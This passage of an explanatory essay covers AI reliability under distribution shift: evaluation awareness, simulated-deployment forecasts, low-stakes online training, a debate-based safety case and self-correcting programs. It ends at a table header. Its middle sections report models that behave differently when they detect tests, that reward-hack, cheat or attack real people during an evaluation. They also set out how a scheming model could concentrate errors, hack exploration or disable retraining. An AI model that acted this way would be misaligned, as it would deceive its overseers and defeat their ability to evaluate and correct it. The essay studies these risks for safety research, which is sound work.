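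Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions. In one dataset of tissue slides, a model's accuracy at detecting tumours in slides from familiar hospitals poorly predicted its accuracy at a new one. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues showed in 2025 that the line can also be an artefact of pooling different kinds of example. In standard benchmarks they found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the new data, on which models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions did worse. The two celebrity classifiers in the table fit this finding, since the one with the higher average accuracy classified only 37.8% of its worst group correctly, compared with 86.7% for the other.

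### Groups nobody listed

All the worst-group methods need someone to name the groups, at least in the data used to choose the final model. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, averaging about 0.1% of the data each. By the group bound, a model with an average error of 1% could then fail on every example in a group of that size. Testing each group separately also takes a lot of data. A group that makes up one in 10,000 examples supplies about 100 of a million test examples, and by the $3/n$ rule, no errors on those 100 would still allow an error rate of about 3%.

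A neglected group can also shrink over time. Słowik and Bottou describe voice assistants that struggle with some accents. Speakers with those accents use the product less and so supply less data, which makes the next model worse for them. To find missed groups, Słowik and Bottou recommend a trial deployment in which engineers look for a pattern among the examples with the lowest accuracy. If the engineers find a group, they add it to the data and start again.

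Developers of language models have even more situations to cover, but they can sample them without listing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations come from actual use, the density ratio should stay near 1 unless users change what they ask.

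Once the new model was in use, the team compared the forecasts with what had happened. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 using a standard set of difficult prompts. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall, because many of the rates had barely moved.

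The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own deployment, which removed differences in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so these errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Although the conversations covered what users asked, they left out other things that affect the model's behaviour.

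The sample also excluded business customers, outside software that calls the model, the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files, so it provides no direct evidence about failures specific to those uses. Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations, which Williams and colleagues found give less accurate but still informative forecasts. OpenAI tested this with about 100,000 public conversations and five of its models, and cautioned that older conversations may not reveal the same failures because people now use AI differently.

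### Models that can tell tests from use

Coverage can fail even when the people who wrote the test inputs can't tell them from real ones. If a model can detect a difference they miss, it can behave well in every test and badly in use. Its average loss in testing then gives no information about how it will behave in use, because the inputs that would trigger the bad behaviour have zero probability in tests.

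This suggests how realistic a test has to be. Suppose the model fails more often in use than in tests. Then anyone can distinguish the two, at better than chance, by running the model on an input and checking whether it fails. The difference in failure rates,

$$\Pr_{\text{use}}[\text{failure}] - \Pr_{\text{test}}[\text{failure}],$$

is exactly the advantage this procedure gives. If no procedure that takes about as much computation as the model and the check has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the two rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For a catastrophe that must happen less than once in a million uses, $\varepsilon$ has to be below one in a million. That is a far stricter standard than a test that usually passes for real.

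Current tests fall far short of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines unreleased models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note that some of these properties are weakening faster than the team had anticipated. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

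The 96% figure measures how often the question came up, not how often the model concluded that it was in a test or acted differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a more direct measure. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the test results for this effect.

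Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation come closer to an answer. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding that awareness reduced it. If this holds, tests would make models look safer than they are.

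Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, while giving it a wrong objective lowered the rate. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

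A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added a sentence stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, so this does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result. peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 did exploit an accidental scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task, which suggests that its low rate of cheating on obvious traps may not carry over to real work.

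A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seemed to know that nothing was real, since a model that mistakes real use for a test will behave in use as it does in tests.

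Drawing tests from real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. In the simulated deployments by Williams and colleagues, models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents that work for hours with files, websites and other programs, because the simulation has to imitate all of these convincingly. Williams and colleagues had some success simulating such tools. But real conversations contain few opportunities for catastrophe, and a developer who adds one makes the test less like the conversations it came from.

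## When single mistakes are cheap and the model is retrained

Developers do not have to anticipate every input if they can keep training the model on the inputs it receives in use. The model will handle some new inputs badly until the next round of training, so this works only if a short run of bad decisions does little harm. In 2021 Paul Christiano called this the low-stakes setting and argued that average-case training is enough there, provided the training objective is right.

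### The bound

Suppose a model makes $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the model outputs $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every later decision. Christiano's bound uses two further quantities:

- $\rho$ is the most that one decision can change this value, so $U_t(y) - U_t(y') \le \rho$ for any two outputs.
- $k$ is the delay before retraining. Developers can train the model on everything up to step $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$.

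The target is a total value within $O(\rho k\sqrt T)$ of what an aligned model would achieve.

To reach it, Christiano first splits the total shortfall into the costs of single decisions. Let $y_t$ be the model's actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned model's. Since $U_t(y_t)$ assumes aligned behaviour from step $t+1$ onwards, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel:

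$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

If making only aligned decisions would give a final value of 100, and the three actual decisions reduce that value by 2, 0 and 1, the final value is 97. $U_t$ already includes the long-term effects of each decision.

Each term is at most $\rho$, so the total is at most $\rho T$, and the target allows the model to lose a share $k/\sqrt T$ of that maximum. With $\rho = 1$ and $k = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, this share is 100% after a million decisions, so the bound guarantees nothing at that point. The share falls to 10% after 100 million decisions and 1% after 10 billion.

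### Why a change in the inputs costs little

The sum above is a regret, with the aligned model as the comparison policy. Online learning is the theory of learners that repeatedly make a decision, observe the loss and update. Its basic algorithm, online gradient descent, takes one step against the gradient of each new loss. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that its regret is at most

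$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,GD\sqrt T$$

for convex losses, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and $G$ is the steepest slope of any loss. The next loss may be completely different from all the earlier ones.

A short calculation with a fixed step size $\eta$ explains why. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at the current parameters $\theta_t$, and let $\theta^*$ be the comparison parameters. One step changes the squared distance between them as follows:

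$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2 \le \|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \eta^2G^2.$$

For a convex loss, $g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$ is at least as large as the excess loss $\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta^*)$. A step with a large excess loss therefore brings the parameters closer to $\theta^*$. The squared distance starts at $D^2$ or less and cannot fall below zero, which limits the sum of the excess losses:

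$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta^*)\big] \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2T}{2} = GD\sqrt T \quad\text{for } \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt T}.$$

The textbook's version shrinks the steps over time, so nobody has to know $T$ in advance.

When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining on its mistakes moves it towards parameters that handle the new inputs too. This requires a single $\theta^*$ that does well both before and after the change. If the correct answer to the same input keeps changing, no fixed parameters do well, so low regret against them doesn't mean the model does well.

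Low stakes also make rare failures less serious. The model from the earlier example misbehaves once its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which no adversary could find before deployment. If someone publishes the factors, the bad behaviour appears in the new training data. The model can do at most $\rho k = 1{,}000$ units of damage before the first retraining. If removing the behaviour takes 20 rounds of retraining, the total damage is at most 20,000 units, out of 100 million at stake.

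Christiano worked through the case $k=1$ and expected longer delays to be much the same. For convex losses, the known results are better than the target. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) traces the best possible rate for a fixed delay to an argument from 2002. In that argument, the learner rotates through $k$ separate copies of an algorithm, so the feedback on each copy's last decision has arrived by its next turn. Each copy makes $T/k$ decisions with a regret of order $\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total regret is of order $k\sqrt{T/k} = \sqrt{kT}$. The table compares the two bounds for $k = 1{,}000$, as shares of the total at stake and without constants.

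| Decisions | Christiano's target, $\rho k\sqrt T$ | Best rate for convex losses, $\rho\sqrt{kT}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 10% | 0.32% |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.03% |

Real delays vary, and some consequences take years to appear. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that a learner can ignore the slowest feedback, adding about one unit of loss for each decision whose feedback it ignores. A few very late results therefore matter little, as long as mistakes in the decisions behind them do little damage.

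### Whether the bound holds for neural networks

The calculation does not hold for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. A step against the gradient can lead away from $\theta^*$, or the gradient can vanish while the loss is still high.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a regret bound that grows as $\sqrt T$ for extremely wide deep networks. Close to its random starting weights, such a network is almost a linear function of those weights, so a convex loss on its output is almost convex in the weights. If the convexity inequality is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the regret grows by at most $\varepsilon T$. However, the theorem requires a width that grows as $q^{36}$ to guarantee that the network can fit arbitrary answers to any $q$ well-separated inputs. For ten inputs this is $10^{36}$ units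 per layer, before the other factors, so the result tells us very little about networks of practical size. The weights also have to stay in a small ball around their starting values, and the theorem compares the learner only with networks in that ball.

Christiano acknowledged the gap and gave reasons to expect a similar bound in practice. If gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, both aligned and unaligned models suffer, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and the argument needs almost nothing beyond that explanation. The experiments Christiano knew of were consistent with the theory, and he was prepared to change his mind if other experiments contradicted it.

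Under the second reason, the guarantee holds only if we solve another part of the alignment problem. The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because experiments cover only the loss sequences that somebody tries. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) warns that fixed datasets are not adversarial, and cites Adam, a popular training algorithm that turned out to fail on particular sequences.

### What a wrong objective costs

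The argument also assumes that training can use $U_t$, the true value of each decision. Nobody can compute this, since the best decision may depend on facts that become known only years later. Christiano therefore settled for the weaker aim of doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people can know at the time.

If the objective is systematically wrong, more data do not help. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for this:

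$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt T + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big),$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the share of decisions that the model still gets wrong after successful training. If $\varepsilon'$ is 1%, the bound in the earlier example rises from 10% to 11% at 100 million decisions and from 1% to 2% at 10 billion. However long the model runs, the bound never falls below 1%.

Errors in the objective can be dangerous even when no single decision can do much harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change must be made in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand the combined effect of those steps, an AI system can still do enormous harm. Retraining would not correct the system, because every harmful step would be acceptable under the objective.

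Low stakes also require that the model cannot corrupt its training or seize resources within $k$ decisions. The regret bound relies on every update happening as planned, which the model could prevent by blocking retraining or falsifying the data. If one decision can destroy everything of value, $\rho$ equals the total at stake and the bound is useless. The condition must hold for all AI systems together, since many copies might act at once before anyone retrains them.

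Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's proposal, did not expect the low-stakes assumption to be true in practice, but liked it as a way to set distribution shift aside. He suggested that one could equally well assume the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano replied that this assumption is unclear when a reward could reasonably be extended to a new input in several ways. Shah answered that the reward could be defined for every possible state of the world, but Christiano doubted anyone could say what such a definition would look like.

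Christiano and Shah agreed that it is better to make an assumption about the environment than about the AI system. A researcher who assumes a well-behaved system can assume away the whole difficulty, whereas low stakes are a fact about the problem. Christiano conceded that some room for cheating remains, because $U_t$ depends on the training procedure. Shah liked the low-stakes assumption mainly because the reward then has to be right only on the inputs the model is trained on.

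Another commenter pointed out that this moves the problem of generalisation to the training signal. The model can adapt gradually to new situations, but whoever or whatever judges its decisions has to judge them correctly in those situations from the start.

### A safety case that relies on low stakes

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at AISI, outlined one for a slightly superhuman language model that an AI company uses for its own research. They wanted to rule out sabotage by the model, such as deliberately producing false results.

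In the scenario, one copy of the model advises researchers. It cannot run code, and the company monitors its conversations. Another copy works as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, which might replace one to two weeks of human work, and then reset the datacentre. They ask only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect human judges to be less biased than on questions of value.

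The developers train the model through debate. One copy defends an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who wins. If the rules of the debate work as intended, honesty is the best strategy for both copies. Training continues while the model is in use. A debate evaluates every answer and action, and the developers retrain the model every $k$ steps with the same reward. This is meant to keep the error rate from exceeding some level $\varepsilon$ when the inputs change, or when a model that only pretended to be honest in training starts to behave differently. The finished paper gets a stricter check. A separately trained version of the model debates it $n$ times, and researchers use the paper only if it passes every time.

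The remaining errors could still be part of a plan. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each one does as much harm as possible. They argue that sabotage would require at least $Z$ bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to manage that many in one run.

Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent makes 10 errors per run on average. If errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million contains at least 30. But an agent with the same average could make no errors in two runs out of three and 30 in the third. A scheming model would have a strong incentive to concentrate its errors like this, so the argument requires a limit on the errors in each run, not just on the average over many runs.

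Buhl and colleagues list several other things that could defeat the low-stakes claim:

- Continued training may make the model more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer actions.
- The agent may mislead researchers over many runs with statements that are technically true.
- It may interfere with the resets, or coordinate across runs without communicating, because every run uses the same underlying model.
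- The company may not follow the protocol, or the agent may disable the online training.

Single mistakes do little harm here largely because the datacentre is isolated. An agent with internet access may be able to do serious harm within one task, as Claude Mythos 5 attempted to do in AISI's July 2026 evaluation.

Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. A major gap is that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. They also expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. One idea for such systems is to apply the same training to candidate actions before the system takes any of them. They hope that earlier systems could meanwhile do valuable alignment research under careful conditions.

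### How a judge's errors multiply

The safety case needs human judgements that are mostly right. Buhl and colleagues expected random errors to average out during training and worried only about systematic ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be less confident of this.

They treat debate as an online learning problem in which the learner never sees the correct answer, only the judge's verdict on the arguments the debaters happened to make. In one of their examples, every input has the same correct answer and four possible exchanges of arguments. Three of the exchanges lead to the right verdict, and one, which varies from input to input, leads to the wrong verdict. With a reliable judge, the learner makes fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many inputs it sees.

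Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict on a random third of inputs, whatever the debaters argue. A verdict is then right with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac34 = \tfrac12$ and carries no information, so the learner has to guess. It is wrong on half of the inputs, which is 1.5 mistakes for every failure by the judge. If the judge failed less often, verdicts in this example would be right more often than not, and the learner could average out the noise over enough verdicts.

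Other tasks are more sensitive. Suppose a learner with a perfect judge would make at most $d$ mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some tasks, $m$ misjudged rounds force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $md$. They also give a method that makes at most $16md$ on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except in $m$ corrupted rounds, the number is only

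$$m + O\big(\sqrt{mL} + L\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of mistakes without corruption. With $d = L = 20$ and 1,000 bad rounds in a million, ordinary learning makes about 1,160 mistakes if we ignore constants, while debate can make on the order of 20,000. A judge who is wrong 0.1% of the time could thus produce a model that is wrong about 2% of the time.

This matters for the low-stakes bound because $\varepsilon'$ is multiplied by the total number of decisions, and $\varepsilon'$ may be many times the judge's own error rate. But the lower bound comes from specially constructed tasks, and nobody knows whether research questions resemble them. In another constructed task, opposing debaters can be wrong on half of all inputs, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake.

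### Asking for help when a mistake is permanent

A $\sqrt T$ regret bound gives no protection against irreversible mistakes. If each of $T$ decisions has a probability $1/\sqrt T$ of causing a catastrophe, the average risk shrinks as $T$ grows, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big)^T \approx e^{-\sqrt T}.$$

For 10,000 decisions this is $e^{-100}$. Retraining after a catastrophe comes too late, and a learner that must try an action to learn whether it is safe cannot avoid the risk.

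Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the learner ask a mentor what to do. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ after action $y$ on input $x$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The regret is the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of getting through all $T$ steps:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

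The aim is for both this total and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

The learner never observes the probabilities $\mu_t$, so it has to transfer advice from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which limits the harm from using the mentor's advice for $x'$ on a different input $x$:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

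Here $L$ is a constant and $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the inputs. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably safe for a similar 3.1-millimetre spot.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. If $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly $e^{-11}$, although the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any learner that asks questions on a share of steps approaching zero.

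The positive theorem therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too heavily in any region.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one chosen at random according to the weights. It occasionally asks the mentor in order to update them. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor advised the action it is about to take. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps each one small. For inputs described by $n$ numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret and the number of questions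 are at most about

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)} \quad\text{and}\quad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

With $n = 1$ and a million steps, the learner asks for help on about 10% of steps and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake has a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so together they add at most about 1% to the mentor's own risk.

A system that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn reward, where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the environment. It compares the learner's performance in the states the learner reaches with the mentor's performance in the states the mentor reaches. If the mentor's first action leads to a permanently good state and the learner's leads to a permanently bad one, every later step counts against the learner.

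They prove that if a learner's total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most $R$ for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation, the learner loses at most $(T+1)R$ in reward. Since $R$ approaches zero, the average loss per step does too. Safety in this strong sense also protects reward because one of those risk functions can represent the chance of entering a state from which the learner cannot recover.

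The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs become more complex. In the later paper, the share of steps with questions falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 10,000 steps for $n = 1$, but $10^{22}$ for $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could help considerably.

The learner also has to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from familiar ones, which amounts to solving the open problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A model with its own aims might choose not to ask its mentor, so a separate program would have to enforce the rule. The theorem guarantees only that the learner will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build the system for applications where no reliably safe mentor exists.

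## When correctness on most inputs can be extended to every input

For some tasks, an engineer can take a program that is right on most inputs and build one that is almost certainly right on every input, without finding out where the original fails. For a given input, the new program runs the old one on other, randomly chosen inputs and computes the answer from the outputs. This requires a known rule linking the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for others. Multiplication has such a rule, but nobody knows one for recognising tumours on X-rays.

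### Correcting a program with itself

The method comes from Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Suppose a program $P$ is meant to compute a linear function, one for which $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$. To find $f(x)$, the corrector draws a random $r$ and computes

$$P(x+r) - P(r).$$

Let $f$ multiply its input by 37 and keep the remainder after division by 101, and suppose $P$ always gets $x = 5$ wrong. The correct answer is 84, since $37 \times 5 = 185$. If the corrector draws $r = 20$, it runs $P$ on $x + r = 25$ and $r = 20$ and gets 16 and 33. Their difference is −17, which equals 84 modulo 101.

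Now suppose $P$ is wrong on 5% of inputs, even ones that an enemy chose. Since $r$ is equally likely to be any value, so is $x + r$, whatever $x$ is. Each query therefore has a 5% chance of hitting a bad input, and both replies are right at least 90% of the time. The corrector makes 15 independent attempts and returns the most common answer. This can be wrong only if at least eight attempts fail, which has a probability of at most

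$$\sum_{j=8}^{15}\binom{15}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{15-j} \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 3 in 100,000. With 31 attempts it falls to about 7 in a billion.

The bound holds separately for every $x$, so it still holds if the distribution of inputs shifts. Each query to $P$ is uniformly random whatever $x$ the user chooses, so the bound depends only on $P$'s average error on uniformly random inputs. But $P$ has to answer each query without using the others. A program with a memory could subtract $r$ from $x + r$ to recover $x$, and give wrong answers to both queries.

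This property of a task is called random self-reducibility. As Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains, $f(x)$ must be easy to compute from the values of $f$ at a few points, each of them random. To multiply $x$ by $y$, for example, the corrector splits each number into two random parts and adds up four products:

$$xy = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2.$$

If $P$ is wrong on at most one in 16 pairs of numbers, all four products are right at least three-quarters of the time. The same approach works for modular exponentiation and for multiplying matrices or polynomials over a finite field.

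The engineer still has to know that $P$ is right on most inputs. A tester can check this by comparing $P$'s answers with one another, which avoids relying on a second program that might share $P$'s mistakes. It draws random $x_1$ and $x_2$ and checks whether $P(x_1) + P(x_2) = P(x_1 + x_2)$. A program that always returns zero would pass this check, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to an input changes the answer by the right amount. For modular multiplication, the tester almost always passes a program that is wrong on at most one input in 864, and almost always fails one that is wrong on at least one in 16. It may pass or fail a program whose error rate is between those two.

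### Harder problems with the same property

Self-correction also works for problems that nobody can solve quickly, such as computing the permanent of a square matrix. The permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, it is $ad + bc$. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing permanents is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

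In 1991 Richard Lipton showed that the permanent is random self-reducible when the matrix entries are numbers modulo a large enough prime. To find the permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix $A$, the corrector draws a random matrix $B$ and queries the permanents of $A + B$, $A + 2B$ and so on up to $A + (n+1)B$. Each of these matrices is uniformly random by itself. The permanent of $A + tB$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so these $n+1$ values determine it. Its value at $t = 0$ is the permanent of $A$.

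If $A$ has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, $B$ has rows $(5, 1)$ and $(2, 6)$, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, the three replies are 9, 6 and 1. The value at zero of a polynomial of degree 2 is three times the first reply, minus three times the second, plus the third: $27 - 18 + 1 = 10$. This matches the direct calculation, $1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$. A 20-by-20 matrix takes 21 queries, so if $P$ is wrong on 1% of matrices, an attempt succeeds at least 79% of the time. Later versions tolerate far more errors by treating wrong replies like damaged symbols in an error-correcting code.

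A program that quickly computes the permanent of most matrices would therefore give a fast randomised method for all matrices, and so for counting satisfying assignments. Since hardly anyone expects such a method to exist, the permanent is probably hard to compute for typical matrices too. Cryptographers want this kind of result because a key is a random instance of a problem, and breaking it has to be as hard as solving the worst instance.

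In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that a fast method for finding short vectors in certain random lattices could be used to find approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for learning with errors in 2005, though his reduction needs a quantum computer.

One step of Regev's argument is as simple as the linear example. The problem supplies random vectors $a$ with noisy products $b = a\cdot s + e$ and asks for the secret $s$. Anyone can draw a random vector $t$ and add $a \cdot t$ to each $b$:

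$$b + a\cdot t = a\cdot(s+t) + e.$$

This is the same problem, but its secret $s + t$ is uniformly random. A solver that works for only one secret in a hundred would therefore find any given secret after about a hundred tries on average, if we choose a new $t$ for each try and check each candidate against the equations.

### Why NP-complete problems probably lack it

Verifying ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem. If such problems had a self-corrector, a verifier that was right about most networks, in a suitable distribution, could be made right about all of them. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, give strong evidence that NP-complete problems have no non-adaptive self-corrector, meaning one that fixes all its queries before receiving any answers. The self-correctors for linear functions and the permanent are non-adaptive.

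If an NP-complete problem had such a corrector, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy classifies problems by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for every", as in "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning move". The collapse would mean that alternations beyond the third never make problems harder, which most complexity theorists do not believe. Feigenbaum and Fortnow had reached the same conclusion in 1993 from the stronger assumption of a non-adaptive random self-reduction.

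Using the permanent does not avoid this. A program can translate a formula into a matrix, but the corrector then needs the permanents of random matrices, which do not translate back into formulas. It therefore requires a program that computes permanents, not just one that solves 3-SAT.

The theorem does not rule out correctors that choose each query based on earlier replies. Ilango and Lombardi argue that obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code while preserving its behaviour, can serve as a general-purpose reduction from the worst case to the average case. Their approach needs worst-case assumptions beyond P ≠ NP.

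### Randomised smoothing

Small changes rarely alter what a photograph shows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a vote over such changes to get a guarantee for every image close to a given one. Their method adds random noise to the image many times, runs an ordinary classifier $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

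$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and $R$ is 0.64.

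To see why, suppose there are two classes and an opponent moves the image by a vector $\delta$, which moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among classifiers that give the original class 90% of the votes at the original image, the least robust one places all the opposing votes beyond a flat boundary in the direction of $\delta$. That boundary lies $1.28\sigma$ from the image, so the original class keeps its majority until the image has moved that far. The proof requires no assumptions about $f$, so it works for networks of any size.

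The classifier only has to be accurate on average over noisy images, which ordinary training on such images can achieve. Average-case training and a vote together provide a worst-case guarantee near each certified image. The guarantee is only that $g$'s answer stays the same within the radius, so if $g$ misclassifies the original image, it misclassifies every image within the radius.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$. Predicting a label without a certificate takes only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

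Heavy noise makes pictures hard to classify. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) therefore ran each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, before passing it to a standard classifier. They trained neither model themselves. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test pictures that each method classified correctly and certified at a given radius. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is in brackets.

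| Radius | Original method, 2019 | Best of the methods in between | With a diffusion model, 2022 |
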